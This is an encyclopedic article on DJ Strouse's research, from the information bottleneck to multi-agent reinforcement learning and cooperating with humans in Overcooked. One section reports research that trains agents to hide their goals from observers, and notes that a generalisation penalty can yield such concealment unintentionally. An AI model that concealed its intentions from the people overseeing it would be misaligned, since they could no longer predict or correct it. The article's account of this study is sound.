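# DJ Strouse: a research career from physics and information theory to DeepMind and OpenAI

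## Training in physics and neuroscience, and the doctoral work on information (to 2018)

DJ (Daniel) Strouse is an artificial intelligence researcher who trained as a physicist, worked at the laboratory DeepMind and is now at OpenAI. Much of his research since 2018 concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that collects reward. In his best-known paper on AI and people, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), he and four colleagues trained agents to cooperate with strangers without first imitating recorded human play. His doctorate dealt with the more abstract problem of compressing data while keeping the part that helps to predict something else.

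### Education and first papers

Strouse earned a BA in physics and a BS in mathematics at the University of Southern California (USC) in 2011, an MPhil in information engineering at Cambridge in 2012, and a PhD in physics at Princeton in 2018, where he worked in theoretical neuroscience. The dates come from *Daniel Strouse*, a profile by the Krell Institute, which runs the US Department of Energy's computational science fellowship. A Churchill Scholarship paid for his year at Cambridge. In 2011 he turned down a National Science Foundation fellowship in favour of the Department of Energy's, which he held from 2012 to 2016, and in 2013 he won a Hertz Foundation fellowship. He did a research placement at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 2014. He also spent summers in industry at DeepMind, Spotify and the games company Zynga, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Daniel Strouse, PhD*.

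*Levinson's theorem for graphs* (Childs and Strouse, 2011), his earliest paper, is pure quantum physics. Andrew Childs was then at the University of Waterloo's Institute for Quantum Computing, which Strouse also gave as an affiliation. The paper studies a quantum particle moving along the edges of a network that has a finite part and an endless path attached to one of its vertices. A wave that comes in along the path bounces back with its phase shifted by an amount that depends on its momentum. Some states, called bound states, stay trapped near the finite part.

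Levinson's theorem, a classic result about ordinary quantum scattering, connects the two by showing that the phase of the reflected wave determines the number of bound states. Childs and Strouse proved a version for networks. If the finite part has m vertices besides the one that joins the path, the number of bound states equals m minus half the number of times the phase winds around the circle as the momentum runs through its full range. States on the borderline between trapped and travelling count as half. With three such vertices and a winding number of four, there is one bound state. The proof extends the reflection coefficient to the whole complex plane, counts its zeros and poles inside the unit circle, and matches them to bound states. Other researchers had already used scattering on graphs to design quantum algorithms. A follow-up, *Levinson's theorem for graphs II* (2012), dropped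 a minor technical condition and allowed more than one attached path.

Strouse also worked on memory with Bartlett Mel's neuroscience group at USC. *How Dendrites Affect Online Recognition Memory* (Wu, Mel and colleagues, 2019) modelled a network that is shown each pattern once and must later recognise it as familiar. Most earlier models had treated a neuron as a single point, but this one included dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, and let each dendrite learn separately. The paper tested whether many short dendrites or a few long ones store more when the total number of synapses is fixed.

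Capacity was highest with dendrites of intermediate size. For patterns that activate 1.5% of the input fibres, it peaked at about 30,000 patterns, with 256 synapses on each dendrite. The peak stayed between 100 and 500 synapses over a more than twentyfold range of pattern densities, and Wu and colleagues point out that dendrites in memory-related areas of the brain are about that size. The paper came out after Strouse's PhD but lists Strouse's affiliation as Princeton's physics department.

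### Bialek, Schwab and the measurement of information

Strouse's doctoral adviser was William Bialek, a Princeton physicist who studies living systems, from single molecules to brains and flocks of birds. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *William S. Bialek* highlights his demonstrations that some living systems come very close to the limits set by physics, and the Simons Foundation's *William Bialek, Ph.D* highlights his work on coding and computation in the brain. Strouse wrote the main papers of his doctorate with David Schwab, a theorist first at Northwestern University and then at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York. According to his Princeton University page, Bialek helped launch the Graduate Center's Initiative for the Theoretical Sciences, where Schwab later worked.

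Information theory suits this kind of physics because nobody knows in advance which features of the world a group of neurons encodes, or how. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related without assuming a form for the relationship, whereas an ordinary correlation assumes one, usually a straight line. Mutual information is also measured in bits, so a physicist can compare how much information a cell transmits with the most it could transmit. The doctoral papers are based on three quantities.

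Entropy, H(T), is the average uncertainty about a variable T, and the average number of bits needed to store it. The formula is H(T) = −Σ q(t) log q(t), where q(t) is the probability of each value t. If T is a cluster label and each of two clusters holds half the data, the entropy is one bit. If one cluster holds three quarters of the data, the label is easier to guess and the entropy falls to 0.81 bits.

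The mutual information between two variables, I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about T. H(T) is the initial uncertainty about T, and H(T|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero when the variables are independent, and it is symmetric, so knowing T reduces uncertainty about X by the same amount.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q: KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]. It is zero when the two are the same. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so KL divergence is not strictly a distance.

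### The information bottleneck

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s, deliberately left meaning out of it, so a bit about the weather counts the same as a bit of static. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017), the computer scientist Naftali Tishby thought the theory could still define relevance by using a second variable. If X is a photograph and Y is the word "dog", the relevant information in X is whatever helps to predict Y.

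Tishby, Fernando Pereira and Bialek turned this into an optimisation problem in 1999, in *The information bottleneck method*. Given data X and a target Y, look for a compressed variable T that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y).

The first term is the information T contains about the data X, which should be small, and the second is the information it contains about the target Y, which should be large. The user chooses β, which sets the relative weight of the two terms. T depends on Y only through X.

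Strouse and Schwab (2016) gave two examples in slides, also titled *The deterministic information bottleneck*, for a 2016 meeting of the Department of Energy's fellows. In the first, a company sorts its users into groups (T) by their past behaviour (X) to predict what they will buy (Y). In the second, a brain turns what it senses now (X) into neural activity (T) that helps predict what it will sense next (Y).

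In the solution, the probability of assigning a data point x to cluster t is proportional to q(t) · exp(−β·KL), where q(t) is the share of the data already in the cluster and KL measures how much the prediction of Y based on x differs from the prediction based on the whole cluster. Points therefore tend to go to clusters with similar predictions of Y. The assignment is soft, meaning that x belongs to every cluster, with different probabilities.

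The cluster assignments and the clusters' contents depend on each other, so the standard algorithm starts from a guess and updates each in turn. It provably converges, though only to a local optimum. Running it for many values of β traces a curve of the best prediction available at each level of compression.

### Changing one term

Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, objected to the measure of compression. I(X;T) comes from the theory of communication channels, where the cost lies in sending information from X to T. Often the cost lies in storing T instead. For an image that is the file size, and for a clustering it is related to the number of clusters. The natural measure of storage is H(T), so they proposed to minimise

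H(T) − βI(T;Y).

The two objectives differ by H(T|X), the randomness in the assignment. This term explains why the original method's best solutions are random, which had puzzled its users. Because I(X;T) equals H(T) − H(T|X), adding noise to the assignments lowers I(X;T), which the original method penalizes. I(X;T) can be brought to zero in two opposite ways. One puts every data point into a single cluster. The other scatters every point evenly over all the clusters, which takes the most storage possible and conveys nothing. The original objective treats these as equally good compression, but H(T) is zero for the first and at its maximum for the second.

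The new objective is harder to solve directly. In the usual calculation, the assignment probabilities appear in the equation only through the H(T|X) term, and that term is now gone. Strouse and Schwab got around this with a family of objectives,

H(T) − αH(T|X) − βI(T;Y),

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is the original bottleneck. For any α above zero the calculation goes through, and the probability of assigning x to t is proportional to

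exp{ [log q(t) − β·KL] / α }.

Now let α shrink towards zero. Dividing by a smaller and smaller number stretches the gaps between the clusters' scores, until the cluster with the largest score has all the probability. In the limit, each x goes to the one cluster t with the largest

log q(t) − β·KL.

This is the deterministic information bottleneck. Strouse and Schwab did not impose hard assignments. They changed the cost, and hard assignments followed.

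In a constructed example of the rule, using natural logarithms, cluster A holds 0.75 of the data and has a KL divergence of 0.30 from x. Cluster B holds 0.25 of the data but matches x more closely, with a KL divergence of 0.05.

| β | Score of A | Score of B | Deterministic assignment | Probability of A in the original method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.89 | −1.49 | A | 0.65 |
| 10 | −3.29 | −1.89 | B | 0.20 |

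At β = 2 compression matters more, so x joins the big cluster, A, despite the worse match. At β = 10 prediction matters more and x joins B, with the switch at a β of about 4.4. The original method never assigns x entirely to one cluster, and changing β only shifts the probabilities. Lowering α brings the result closer to a definite assignment. At β = 2 the probability of A is 0.65 for α = 1, 0.77 for α = 0.5 and 0.997 for α = 0.1.

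This is one step with the clusters held fixed. In the full algorithm, every reassignment changes the clusters' sizes and predictions, so the algorithm has to recompute the scores. The log q(t) term makes large clusters larger, and a cluster that loses its last member has a score of minus infinity, so no point ever returns to it. The number of clusters in use can therefore only fall, which lets a user start with too many and have the algorithm discard the surplus.

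### How well it works

Strouse and Schwab tested both methods on synthetic data, using randomly drawn joint distributions of X and Y. As expected, the deterministic method did much better at minimising its own new objective. The more useful result is that it did about as well as the original method on the original objective. Starting the original method from nearly single-cluster solutions narrowed the gap on the new objective but did not close it.

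The reported gain in speed shrank between versions. In the April 2016 draft, which used 1,024 inputs, 1,024 target values and up to 256 clusters, the average run took 171 minutes with the original method and 6 with the new one. The December 2016 revision used 256 inputs and 32 target values and reported a speed-up of 2 to 5 times. The smaller figure is safer to quote, because Strouse and Schwab warned in the April draft that the advantage might depend on the dataset and on when one stops the algorithm. Neither version tested the method on real data, which they acknowledged was still to do, and they noted that the nearly straight curves in their results indicate rather simple data. The paper appeared at the conference UAI in 2016 and in the journal *Neural Computation* in 2017, according to the page *DJ Strouse* in the bibliography dblp.

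Noam Slonim and Tishby had already published a hard-clustering version of the bottleneck in 1999, which starts with every point in its own cluster and merges clusters one pair at a time. Strouse and Schwab's contribution was to derive hard clusters from a cost function, with a parameter (α) that can be adjusted to recover soft ones. They also expected their method to be faster than the merging one, but had not checked.

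Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk later described a more serious difficulty in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (2018). It arises when X completely determines Y, as when every photograph has exactly one correct label. Changing β then fails to trace out the curve, because a single solution, in which T copies the label, is optimal over the whole useful range of β. Every level of compression also has a trivial optimal solution, such as copying the label some of the time and otherwise outputting a constant, so a solution can be optimal without being an interesting summary. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that these problems also affect the deterministic variant, and that they persist approximately when X nearly determines Y. Many classification tasks are like this, which limits where either method is useful, though they also proposed an altered objective that recovers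 the curve.

Theoretical results on how much information hard assignment loses have been more encouraging. In *Bottleneck Problems*, Asoodeh and Calmon (2020) connected the deterministic variant to scalar quantization, the engineering problem of rounding a signal to a limited set of values, which let them use known bounds. For example, if Y is a fair coin flip and X is Y plus standard Gaussian noise, a deterministic one-bit summary of X can keep at least 2/π, or about 64%, of the information that X carries about Y.

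### Choosing the number of clusters

Most people who cluster data have no target variable and want to group points that lie close together. The usual tools are k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre, and Gaussian mixture models, which fit a set of bell-shaped distributions to the data. With k-means, the user has to choose the number of clusters beforehand. In *The information bottleneck and geometric clustering*, Strouse and Schwab (2017) adapted their method to this problem and found that it could help choose that number.

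Strouse and Schwab let X be the index of a data point and Y its location, so that cluster labels should preserve information about where points are. Susanne Still, Bialek and Léon Bottou had tried the same thing in 2003 and claimed that the bottleneck reduces to k-means when there is enough data. Strouse and Schwab concluded that this was wrong, correcting a paper by Strouse's adviser. The 2003 paper had given each point one exact location. The distributions of two points in different places then do not overlap, so the KL divergence between them is infinite however close the points are, and every point ends up in its own cluster. An algebraic error had hidden this by bringing the positions of the cluster centres back into the calculation.

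The repair was to blur each point into a small Gaussian cloud of width s, so that neighbours overlap and distant points do not.

To pick the number of clusters, they looked at the curve of information kept against entropy used. Its slope at any solution is 1/β. Where the curve has a sharp corner, or "kink", a single solution stays optimal over a wide range of β, so it does not depend on setting the trade-off precisely. They measured each kink by its angle. With made-up numbers, a solution that is optimal from β = 1.5 to β = 30 has an angle of about 32 degrees, and one that is optimal only from β = 5 to β = 6 has an angle of about 2 degrees. They recommended the solution with the largest angle. The original bottleneck offers no such guide, because it uses every available cluster whatever β is.

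They tried this on four toy datasets. With three evenly spaced clouds of points, the three-cluster solution had by far the largest kink over a wide range of blurring widths s. When two of the three clouds sat close together, the method gave three clusters at s = 2, two at s = 8, and roughly a tie at s = 4. Five unevenly spaced clouds gave five clusters at small widths and two at the largest. A single cloud gave no strong kink, which is reassuring because some clustering methods would split it.

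The user therefore chooses the scale, s, instead of the number of clusters. This seems reasonable, because whether the middle dataset has two clusters or three depends on the scale, and a distance is often easier to justify than a count.

Strouse and Schwab also compared the method with Gaussian mixture models and k-means. For two Gaussian clusters with very little blur, and with either β = 1 or clusters of equal size, the boundary is exactly the same as in a Gaussian mixture model. In one example with 1,000 points, more blur moved the boundary towards that of k-means, though they warn that this need not happen in general. The main practical limit is the number of dimensions, because the algorithm stores its probabilities in a table over all of space, and the table grows exponentially with each added dimension. They suggested replacing the table with a neural network, as other researchers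 had already done for the original bottleneck, but did not build that version.

Strouse completed the PhD the following year. The Hertz Foundation lists his thesis as *Optimization of Mutual Information in Learning Explorations in Science* and describes its theme as applying information theory to problems in machine learning. By then he had interned at DeepMind with the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick and expanded his research from clustering to include agents.

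## Information measures in agents that learn (2018 to 2021)

In Strouse's clustering work, mutual information measured how much a cluster label preserved about the data. In a learning agent, it can measure how much the agent's behaviour reveals about its goal, or how strongly one agent's actions depend on another's. Strouse co-wrote four papers along these lines between 2018 and 2021, two as first author. ML Anthology's *Strouse, Dj* lists all four at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. The experiments used small grid worlds and simple video games. The first paper raised the problem of how to prepare an agent for a partner it has never met, which Strouse came back to later.

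### Botvinick and the start at DeepMind

Matthew Botvinick, a co-author of two of the four papers, came to AI through medicine. He finished college at Stanford in 1989, medical school at Cornell in 1994 and a PhD in psychology and cognitive neuroscience at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. He taught at the University of Pennsylvania until 2007 and then at Princeton until he joined DeepMind in 2016, according to the Simons Foundation's *Matthew Botvinick, M.D., Ph.D*. His last years at Princeton overlapped with Strouse's first. By October 2019 he was DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, according to *Thinking Outside the Brain*, Hartle's (2019) profile for Carnegie Mellon.

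The Simons Foundation page still lists Matthew Botvinick as a senior director at DeepMind, which is out of date. Anthropic hired him to lead work on AI and the rule of law at its new Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of powerful AI on society. Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* reported the appointment in March 2026. *Matthew Botvinick*, a biography on the civics education site iCivics, gives the same post and adds that he is board-certified in psychiatry and a senior fellow at Yale Law School.

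Strouse probably joined DeepMind in late 2018 or at the very start of 2019, judging by the affiliations on his papers. Two papers that, according to dblp, he and his co-authors posted in August and October 2018 list him at Princeton, and one from January 2019 lists him at DeepMind. Affiliations can lag, though, and the paper on dendrites still listed him at Princeton in May 2019. The Hertz Foundation describes him as a former senior research scientist at DeepMind and the Krell Institute as a research scientist there, but neither profile gives a start date or the year of an internship.

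### Sharing and hiding a goal

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) studied two agents, Alice and Bob, in the same small world. Each episode has a randomly chosen goal, which Alice receives as an input and Bob has to infer by watching her. Alice should make this easy if Bob is a friend and hard if he is a rival. Strouse was the first author, and the others were Botvinick, Schwab, and Max Kleiman-Weiner and Josh Tenenbaum of MIT. Kleiman-Weiner, like Strouse, had Hertz funding.

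Earlier methods either gave Alice an explicit model of the observer or trained the two agents together. Strouse and his co-authors wanted to train Alice alone, because practice with a partner can be expensive or dangerous. They did it by adding one term to the quantity that Alice's training maximises:

expected reward + βI.

Here I is the mutual information between the goal and Alice's behaviour. A positive β gives Alice a bonus for revealing the goal, and a negative β penalizes her for it. The size of β sets how much reward she should give up to reveal or hide the goal. Alice only needs to know in advance whether Bob will be a friend or a rival.

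They tried two versions of I. The first, "action information", is I(A;G|S), or how much Alice's action A reveals about the goal G to someone who can already see the state S. It can be written as an average KL divergence,

I(A;G|S) = average of KL[π_g(a|s), π_0(a|s)],

where π_g is Alice's policy for the current goal and π_0 is a "base policy", the average of Alice's policies over all the goals. The base policy is what Alice would do out of habit, without knowing the goal.

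In a constructed example, Alice has two equally likely goals, and at one square she goes left 90% of the time for one goal and right 90% of the time for the other. Her base policy there is half left and half right, and her action reveals 0.53 bits about the goal. It would reveal the full bit if she always went left for one goal and right for the other, and nothing if she went up for both.

The second version, "state information", is I(S;G), or how much Alice's location reveals about the goal. It suits an observer who cannot see her actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints. The drawback is that the algorithm has to count how often Alice visits each state under each goal.

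In the action version, training adds β times the KL divergence to the reward at every step. This steers Alice towards future states where her actions will reveal her goal if β is positive, and away from them if β is negative. A second term in the update directly changes the action probabilities in the current state.

Mutual information is only a proxy for how well Bob will do. No observer can guess the goal better than chance from the variables the measure covers when it is zero, but Bob may still lack the capacity to decode the information when it is high. Strouse and colleagues showed that in a simple game where Bob only has to guess which of two goals is right, reducing Bob's uncertainty is equivalent to increasing Bob's expected reward. The two are less closely linked when there are more goals or the task unfolds over time.

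### The two games

The first test was a five-by-five grid with the goal in either the top left or the top right corner. Reaching the correct corner earned 1 point, reaching the wrong one lost 1, and walking into a wall lost 0.1. With β = 0.025, Alice went left from most squares when the goal was on the left, and right when it was on the right, so the first move revealed the goal. With β = −0.025, Alice went up first and turned only when a further delay would have lengthened the route. Hiding the goal did not reduce Alice's reward here, because the grid has many equally short routes.

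Strouse and colleagues then froze Alice and trained Bob, whose network had a memory for Alice's positions and moves. They trained five Alices of each kind and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported the best Bob of each ten. Bob's time to reach the goal, relative to Alice's, was about 30% longer when Alice hid the goal than when Alice shared it, and the hiding Alice won the race more often. Results for an Alice trained on reward alone fell between the two, closer to those for the sharing Alice.

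In the second game, Alice had to pick up a key before going through one of two doors, and could carry only one key. A door-specific key revealed the goal. A master key hid it by opening both doors, but was on a longer route. Bob started closer to the doors and so would win if Alice revealed the goal early.

With β at zero or 0.25, Alice always took the short route, and Bob won or tied in nearly every episode. With β = −0.25, Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, and Bob then won or tied much less than half the time. In those runs, Alice had learned in solo training to give up reward to beat a rival it had not yet met. The other runs failed to find this strategy, so the method was not reliable.

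The evidence is stronger for hiding intentions than for sharing them. In both games, the goal of an Alice trained on reward alone was already fairly easy to infer, so the sharing bonus had little to improve. Bob also had 200,000 training steps in the first game to get used to one fixed Alice, so only Alice trained without a partner.

### Would people understand such agents?

Reinforcement learning agents often plan in ways that seem opaque to observers, and they often behave unexpectedly when their reward function does not match what the designer wanted. Strouse and colleagues argued that if training also made an agent share its high-level intentions, an operator or collaborator would be more likely to understand, predict and explain its decisions, which they considered a key requirement for machines that people can trust.

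This is plausible, but no people took part in the experiments. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether a person would interpret the agent's actions correctly. In the grid, an Alice that goes up for the left goal and right for the right goal reveals as much as one that goes left and right, yet a newcomer would find "up" ambiguous. The method makes the designer's goal easy to infer, but if the reward attached to that goal is wrong, the agent can signal the goal clearly and still do something nobody wanted.

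The obvious worry is that the same method can train agents to hide their intentions if one parameter is made negative. The paper presents this as an advantage, since that parameter covers both cooperation and competition, and suggests financial trading as one use. Someone watching the hiding Alice alone in the key-and-door game would see her take a slightly long route, with no rival in sight to explain it. In these experiments somebody had to choose the negative sign deliberately, but a paper from a few months later showed that there are other reasons to choose it.

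### InfoBot: habits and decision points

In *InfoBot* (2019), Anirudh Goyal, Riashat Islam and colleagues trained agents to maximise reward minus β times the action information. This is the "hide" setting, but without a rival. The researchers wanted agents to form habits that work for many goals and to depart from them only when it is worthwhile. Strouse was third of eight authors, after Goyal and Islam of the Montreal institute Mila, and Botvinick was also an author. The name comes from the information bottleneck, although the method maximises reward rather than information about a target.

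The penalty helped agents cope with new places. When the task was to find an object in a set of nine rooms, agents trained with the penalty in small rooms succeeded 61% of the time in much larger ones, compared with 24% for the same network without it. A developer could therefore choose the negative sign only to improve generalisation, and end up with an agent whose actions reveal less about its goal. Strouse and colleagues had already noticed a possible link between transfer and competitive strategies, but did not explore it.

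Even with the penalty, an agent must sometimes act on its goal. In a T-shaped maze with a possible goal at each end of the bar, the agent walks up the stem whichever goal it has, and only has to choose at the junction. Goyal and colleagues called such places "decision states" and found them by looking for places where the KL divergence between the goal-dependent behaviour and the habit was large. They then froze the part of the network that detects decision states and used it to train a new agent. The new agent earned a bonus for reaching decision states, and the bonus shrank with repeated visits.

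They tested this on mazes of connected rooms, with a detector trained on two-room mazes. With five rooms, the new agent reached the goal 85% of the time. An agent with a curiosity bonus, which rewards surprising observations, reached it 54% of the time, and one with a bonus for visiting rarely visited places never did. With three rooms, those two methods did slightly better than the new agent, at 95% to its 90%, so its advantage appeared only in the harder mazes.

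The paper also connects the penalty to cognitive science, where Botvinick had worked on the cost of mental effort. People tend to rely on habit when they can, and overriding a habit seems to carry a subjective cost. InfoBot suggests that such a cost might be useful because it encourages habits that carry over to new situations.

### Rewarding influence on others

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) applied mutual information to the actions of several agents, giving an agent extra reward for changing what other agents do. The paper appeared at ICML in 2019. Natasha Jaques, then at MIT and DeepMind, led the project. Strouse was sixth of eight authors, so most of the credit belongs to others. The third author was Edward Hughes, who later co-authored work with Strouse on cooperation with people.

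To compute the reward, the algorithm calculates the probabilities of agent j's next action given the action that agent k actually chose. It then repeats the calculation for other actions k could have taken and averages the results. The influence reward is the KL divergence between j's probabilities given k's real action and this average. If k's action does not change j's probabilities, the reward is zero. Averaged over many episodes, the reward estimates the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

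The tests used two games in which a group does best if its members cooperate but each member gains in the short run by being selfish. In *Harvest*, agents share a limited supply of apples. In *Cleanup*, somebody has to clean a river for the common good while others are free to pick apples. Groups with the influence reward eventually collected more in total than ordinary groups, and more than groups whose members could see each other's actions but got no such reward. In one run of *Cleanup*, the influential agent moved only when going after an apple. The others could therefore tell from its movements when there were apples outside their view.

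Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might influence another in a non-cooperative way, and that the outcome may depend on the game and the weight of the influence bonus. They considered this less of a problem in a second version, which applied the bonus only to messages, because a listener trained on its own reward can ignore useless messages. Agents that were influenced by messages more often tended to receive more reward themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*. But these agents met repeatedly, so a misleading speaker would have lost its influence, and the researchers warned that this may not hold for one-off encounters.

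The first version also needed access to the other agents' policies. A third version was more realistic because each agent learned to predict the others from their observed behaviour. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly rewards an agent for its effect on another agent's next state.

### Disagreement as a reason to explore

The last of the four papers, *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021), is about agents that teach themselves a set of distinct "skills" with no partner and no external reward. Strouse was the first of five authors, all at DeepMind, and a note marks the last, Steven Hansen, as an equal contributor.

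In this kind of training, the agent receives a random skill label and acts for a while. A classifier then guesses the label from where the agent ended up. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave the correct label, minus the logarithm of the probability of guessing it by chance. With 64 labels, a confident correct guess earns the agent 6 bits and a chance-level guess earns it zero. The agent does well if each label reliably leads it to a different place. This objective is close to the state information of the 2018 paper with a positive β, except that a random label replaces the goal.

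The classifier has no training data from places the agent has never visited, so its predictions there are poor, the reward is low, and the agent learns to stay where it has already been. Strouse and colleagues called this pessimistic exploration. The ordinary reward penalises the agent whenever the classifier is uncertain, whether because two skills lead to the same place, which the agent should avoid, or because the place is new, which the agent should explore.

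Their solution was to train several classifiers and give the agent a bonus when the classifiers' predictions differ. The bonus is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. With two skills and two classifiers, if each classifier predicts a different skill with certainty, the average prediction is 50/50 and the bonus is one bit. If both predict 50/50, their agreement indicates that the skills overlap, and the bonus is zero. With enough data, the classifiers converge and the bonus disappears.

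In a grid of four rooms that allowed at most 103 skills, agents without the disagreement bonus learned fewer than 30 and barely left the first room. The best runs with the bonus reached about 90. A bonus for reaching rarely visited squares worked about as well there, but counting visits is impractical in video games, which have too many possible screens. Across 57 Atari games, the disagreement bonus increased the number of skills learned, while a standard exploration bonus for such games did not help significantly.

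Other researchers soon took up the idea. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) used the bonus in imitation learning. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) pointed out that the bonus runs out. Once a few skills have explored a region, the classifiers agree about it, and the remaining skills have no incentive to go there.

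## Training agents to cooperate with people without human data (2021 and after)

In his experiments with Alice and Bob, Strouse studied how to prepare an agent to work with other agents it had never met. In 2021 he took up the same problem with human partners. The goal was zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating well with a partner not met in training. The prevailing view was that this required data on how people play.

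Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) had made that case in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and plate and deliver it. Both get the same reward for each soup. Agents trained by self-play, with copies of themselves, did very well together but much worse with a model of a human player. Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play had worked in games such as Go and StarCraft because those games are competitive. An agent gains when an opponent makes an unexpected mistake, but in a cooperative game a teammate's mistake hurts them both.

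Their remedy, behavioural cloning play, was to record about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, train a network to imitate the players, and then train an agent with the imitator as its partner. In a test with 60 people, this agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or in a small population. It did better in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the other agents in the remaining two.

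### Why self-play produces rigid partners

Suppose two agents walk towards each other in a corridor that has a left and a right lane, as seen from above. They get past each other only if they choose different lanes. If the first agent goes left with probability p and the second with probability q, they pass with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

A small increase in p changes this in proportion to 1 − 2q. If q starts at 0.45, the first agent does slightly better by going left, so training raises p. Once p is above one half, the second agent does better by going right, so q falls, and this continues until each agent always uses its own lane. If q starts at 0.55, the agents end up with the lanes swapped. Either arrangement works perfectly for agents trained together, but agents from different runs may block each other, and they have had little practice at stepping aside.

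Population play, which trains a group of agents together by pairing them at random, does not solve this. An agent that follows the majority's rule passes more often, so the whole group tends towards one rule. Carroll and colleagues saw this in a ring-shaped kitchen, where their self-play and population agents usually kept to one direction of travel and repeatedly collided with people until the person gave way.

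### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues argued that an agent mainly needs varied training partners, none of which has to imitate a person. The five authors, all at DeepMind, were Strouse, Botvinick, Edward Hughes, Kevin McKee and Richard Everett. A note marks Everett as an equal contributor.

Hughes had co-written the social influence paper and led *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), about agents trained with a penalty for unequal rewards. He and McKee were co-authors of the review *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). McKee had studied how people form impressions of AI. He had also co-written *Quantifying Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with Everett, about varying an agent's surroundings and its partners.

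The method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), starts by training 32 agents separately by self-play. Each has a different random seed, which sets the starting weights of its network. The program saves a copy of each agent every 10 million steps over a run of a billion steps. It then keeps three copies of each: the untrained agent, the fully trained one, and the one whose score is closest to half the final score. This makes a pool of 96 partners with no training beyond the original 32 runs.

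The partners then stop learning, and a new agent trains with one of them, drawn at random, in each game. It maximises its average score over the pool:

(1/96) Σ score(agent, partner i).

Because the partners no longer change, the new agent has to adapt to them. Its network has a memory, so its behaviour can depend on what the partner has done so far in the game.

Using different seeds gives the agent partners with different conventions. In the corridor, if each of the 32 runs were equally likely to settle on either rule, the chance of all of them settling on the same one would be about one in two billion. The saved copies add partners with different levels of skill, since an agent trained only with experts gets no practice with slow or unhelpful partners.

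### Tests with agents and with people

Strouse and colleagues first tested FCP agents with three kinds of unfamiliar partner: an agent that imitated recorded human play, as a stand-in for people, a varied set of self-play agents, and untrained agents. With all three, FCP agents delivered more soups than agents trained by self-play, population play or behavioural cloning play. To see which parts of the method mattered, the researchers also trained versions without the saved copies, in one of which they varied the design of the partners' networks.

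| Test partner | FCP | Without past versions | Without past versions, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human stand-in | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

*Average deliveries per game of 540 steps.*

With the human stand-in, FCP made 8.4 deliveries when the pool came from 4 seeds, 10.2 with 16, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128, so the benefit levels off at about 32. A pool of 4 seeds and their past versions, 12 partners in all, did much better than a pool of 32 experts. In this game, a range of skill among partners seems to matter more than a large number of conventions.

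In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of the five kitchens, partnered with the agents in random order. They earned ten cents for each soup, and after every second game they rated their preference between their last two partners. Teams with FCP delivered more soups than teams with any baseline (p < 0.001 for each comparison).

The preference for FCP was less decisive. People clearly preferred it to self-play (p < 0.001), but its lead over behavioural cloning play was barely significant (p = 0.047). Participants sometimes preferred another agent, but only in the two kitchens that put the players in separate rooms, where they can't get in each other's way, so FCP's appeal may have come partly from how it moved. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck.

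The behavioural cloning agent learned from very little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the stand-in for a human player in the agent tests. The other half, which trained the behavioural cloning agent, amounts to about ten minutes of play per kitchen at the speed of the human study, whereas each FCP partner trained for a billion steps. The study is good evidence that FCP beats imitation of a small dataset, but it doesn't show how FCP would compare with imitation of a larger one.

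### Limits, and the statement on alignment

Strouse and colleagues acknowledged testing only one game, with a known and fixed reward. An agent trained this way learns to collaborate on a single task but not to infer what people want in general, and it may be a poor partner if the reward does not match how people approach the task. They had also chosen by hand how to vary the training partners, and a more complex game might need an unrealistically large pool of them. They suggested that combining FCP with imitation of people might work better than either alone.

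They wrote that the method "has no guarantees that the resulting policy aligns with" a partner's preferences, intentions or welfare. It also does not exclude harmful aims, such as those of a partner who wants to hurt others. This is a real concern because the method is meant to make agents adapt to whomever they meet. As a safeguard, they proposed using data on human preferences to fine-tune and filter agents before deployment. Making agents "sufficiently aligned for everyone" would then require deciding whose preferences to use and how to combine them. All five authors signed the statement, so Strouse's individual contribution can't be identified from it.

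Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, co-wrote the 2019 paper, and Strouse and colleagues thanked him for feedback on a draft of theirs. The two papers differ on whether to train an agent specifically for people or to train it so broadly that people are just one more kind of partner.

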